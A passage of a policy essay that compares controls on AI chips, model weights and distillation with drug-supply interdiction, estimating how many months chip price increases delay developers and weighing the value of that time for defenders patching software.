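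A model becomes less useful over time for attacking software that defenders keep repairing. A flaw that a 2026 model can find may be fixed by 2028, because defenders will have searched the same code with better models. Biology offers less of this protection. A model that can help someone make a dangerous virus today will still be a threat in ten years, unless vaccines improve or the materials become harder to get.

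Old weights can also become more capable. Users can fine-tune them with methods invented after the model's release, or connect them to new tools. A test before release therefore gives only a lower limit on what people may eventually do with a model.

### Few developers, for now

A single American metropolitan area can have thousands of cocaine sellers. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed AI models worldwide, although far more companies publish open ones. Most of these companies are legal businesses with offices and investors. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic had shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by the day after the government's order, whereas no government can shut down the cocaine trade by issuing an order.

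Companies that operate legally may also hold back a dangerous product without being ordered to. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time it tested safeguards and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trailed both on a test of turning flaws into working attacks.

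A two-week delay is short compared with a gap of several months, but it is some evidence that a Chinese developer will delay a release over safety. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) recommend going further by making a model's degree of openness depend on its demonstrated safety. They point out that one company can currently publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

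The number of possible suppliers grows as training gets cheaper. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about 1,000-fold in five years. If so, matching a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $100,000 in 2031, and thousands of organizations could afford it. Controls on a handful of developers can delay a new ability but can't keep it scarce for decades.

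### States as buyers and producers

Unlike drug users, China can build its own industry when supply falls. It can subsidize chip factories, pay black-market prices and order its spies to steal weights. A government that considers AI essential to its security may still pay a price that would stop a small company.

The evidence on how governments and companies respond to restrictions is mixed. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) describes a study of a 2007 US rule that restricted certain exports to China. Imports of the targeted goods fell at first, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the restricted technologies. A temporary control can therefore create a lasting substitute. Similarly, Drink and Drugs News reports that the UN thinks the shift from plant-based opiates to synthetic opioids since the Taliban's opium ban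 could be permanent.

Huawei, however, has more trouble making enough chips than finding customers for them. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, estimated that Huawei would produce only about 5 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025, falling to 2 percent in 2027, even though CFR assumed that Huawei would make far more chips than the highest public estimates. The forecast compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's worldwide output, so Huawei could still supply a large share of the Chinese market, especially if China keeps foreign chips out.

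States can also be the most effective enforcers, as the Taliban were with opium and China may have been with fentanyl precursors.

### Lawful users

Most uses of cocaine and heroin are illegal, so a drug seizure rarely takes anything from a lawful user. Pseudoephedrine was an exception because it had many lawful users. AI is a far more extreme case, because nearly all of its use is lawful.

Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. People have built more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. Many of these probably have few users, and a download doesn't necessarily lead to a finished product. Özcan and colleagues, who favor limits on some releases, acknowledge that few studies have measured the economic value of advanced open models. The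 cost of a ban is therefore hard to estimate, but that doesn't justify treating it as zero.

Restricting model weights could deprive some lawful users of a defense against the same threats that worry governments, whereas taking a drug off the market doesn't usually deprive anyone of protection against that drug. Stout argues that a $200-a-month subscription to a closed model can't protect billions of devices, so local models may be the only affordable way to check those devices for signs of an attack.

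### What a doubled chip price buys

A doubled chip price would halve the computing power that a developer can buy with a given budget. To turn that into a delay, one also needs to know how fast leading developers increase their training compute, the number of calculations they use to train a model:

delay in months = 12 × ln(price multiple) ÷ ln(yearly growth in training compute)

If training compute grows fourfold a year, a doubled price delays a developer by six months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that it currently grows fivefold a year, which shortens the delay to 5.2 months. The 90 percent interval for that estimate is fourfold to sixfold growth, or a delay of 4.6 to 6 months.

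The developer stays about five months behind where it would have been, and falls further behind only if the price gap keeps widening.

A doubling of computing costs may be a reasonable summary of current conditions in China, even though a B300 server there costs more than five times the American price. If a developer gets a quarter of its computing power from smuggled chips at 5.5 times the normal price and the rest at the normal price, its average cost is about 2.1 times normal, which corresponds to a delay of 5.6 months. Developers who bought smuggled chips before 2026 paid much less.

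The estimate assumes that the developer's budget grows as planned, with no extra money to cover the higher price. It also assumes that chips are the developer's only large expense, since otherwise the total cost of training would not fully double. Finally, it assumes that training methods stay the same, but Kembery cites research finding that improved methods halve the computing power needed for a given result about every 8.4 months. If the restricted developer benefits from that too, the delay shrinks to about three months.

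Slower growth in training compute would lengthen the delay caused by higher chip prices. Part of the growth comes from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach their useful limit of about nine months by around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, and a doubled chip price would delay a developer by six and a half months.

A developer can also adapt to the higher price. The next table assumes fivefold growth, unchanged training methods, and a developer that responds to scarcity with extra distillation, which cuts the computing power it needs by a third.

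| Developer's response | Computing power, as a share of what it needs | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pays double for all its chips | 50% | 5.2 months |
| Gets half its computing power abroad at the normal price | 67% | 3.0 months |
| Does more distillation | 75% | 2.1 months |
| Does both | 100% | None |

The one-third saving is a guess, since nobody has measured how much distillation helps. But the table suggests that chip controls, limits on remote rentals and protection against distillation depend on one another. A government that enforces only one of them may get very little delay for its money.

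### The argument that controls are futile

AI controls must block many routes to a capability, because a person who wants it needs only one. One developer anywhere can publish a model, and other people can copy it at almost no cost. If nobody publishes, rivals can still train their own models on a closed model's answers. Stout cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese developers had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer.

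On this view, restrictions give governments a temporary advantage but do permanent harm, because chip controls encourage China to build a rival industry and bans on open models mainly burden people who obey them. Just Security argues that export controls can delay a competitor but can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

This is a convincing argument against trying to keep a capability scarce forever, but it is less convincing against trying to delay its spread, because replacing a scarce input can take longer than experts expect. Drug researchers had good reason to think that traffickers would quickly replace any lost supply, yet the shortage described in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* has lasted about three years.

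Stout also wants AI companies to detect and stop fraudulent accounts, which is a way of restricting supply. He mostly objects to restrictions on chips and published weights. The copying argument is strongest once a model is public, and applies much less to a model that only its developer has.

### The argument for buying time

A few months could be very valuable if defenders use them well. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months. Anthropic reported that one of its earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, and that Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

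Each repair protects everyone who installs it, no matter how many attackers later get a capable model. AISI therefore calls the gap between closed and open models a "preparation time" for defenders. Waiting also keeps more options open, because a developer who holds back a model can still publish it later.

A control is worth having if the harm it prevents exceeds its cost:

reduction in the chance of a catastrophe × damage from the catastrophe > cost of the control

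The November 2026 rule on chip rentals had already delayed or canceled $12.58 billion of cloud business. If all of that business were lost and an AI-assisted catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, the rule would break even if it lowered the chance of the catastrophe by about 1.3 percentage points. Some of the business will probably go ahead later or elsewhere, so the loss may be smaller. But nobody knows whether five months of delay would reduce the risk by that much, or at all.

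Delay does little good if people don't install the fixes. Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security fixes, and it built working attacks from 8 of them. Given 21 fixes to the core of Windows, it built 8 attacks that let an ordinary user take full control of the computer. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could do similar work for roughly $1,000 an attack, using Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The blogger jyn wants the industry to use the remaining time to fix as much software as possible, and thinks getting the fixes installed will be the hard part.

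People also disagree about whether defenders benefit more from waiting or from having open models. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face had the staff to run GLM-5.2 during a break-in and many hospitals would struggle to do the same.

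The value of delay therefore depends heavily on the threat. An automatic browser update can protect hundreds of millions of people within days of a fix, so even a few months of early access can help. If a defense against a biological weapon takes years, as Amodei warned, five months would cover only a small part of that time.
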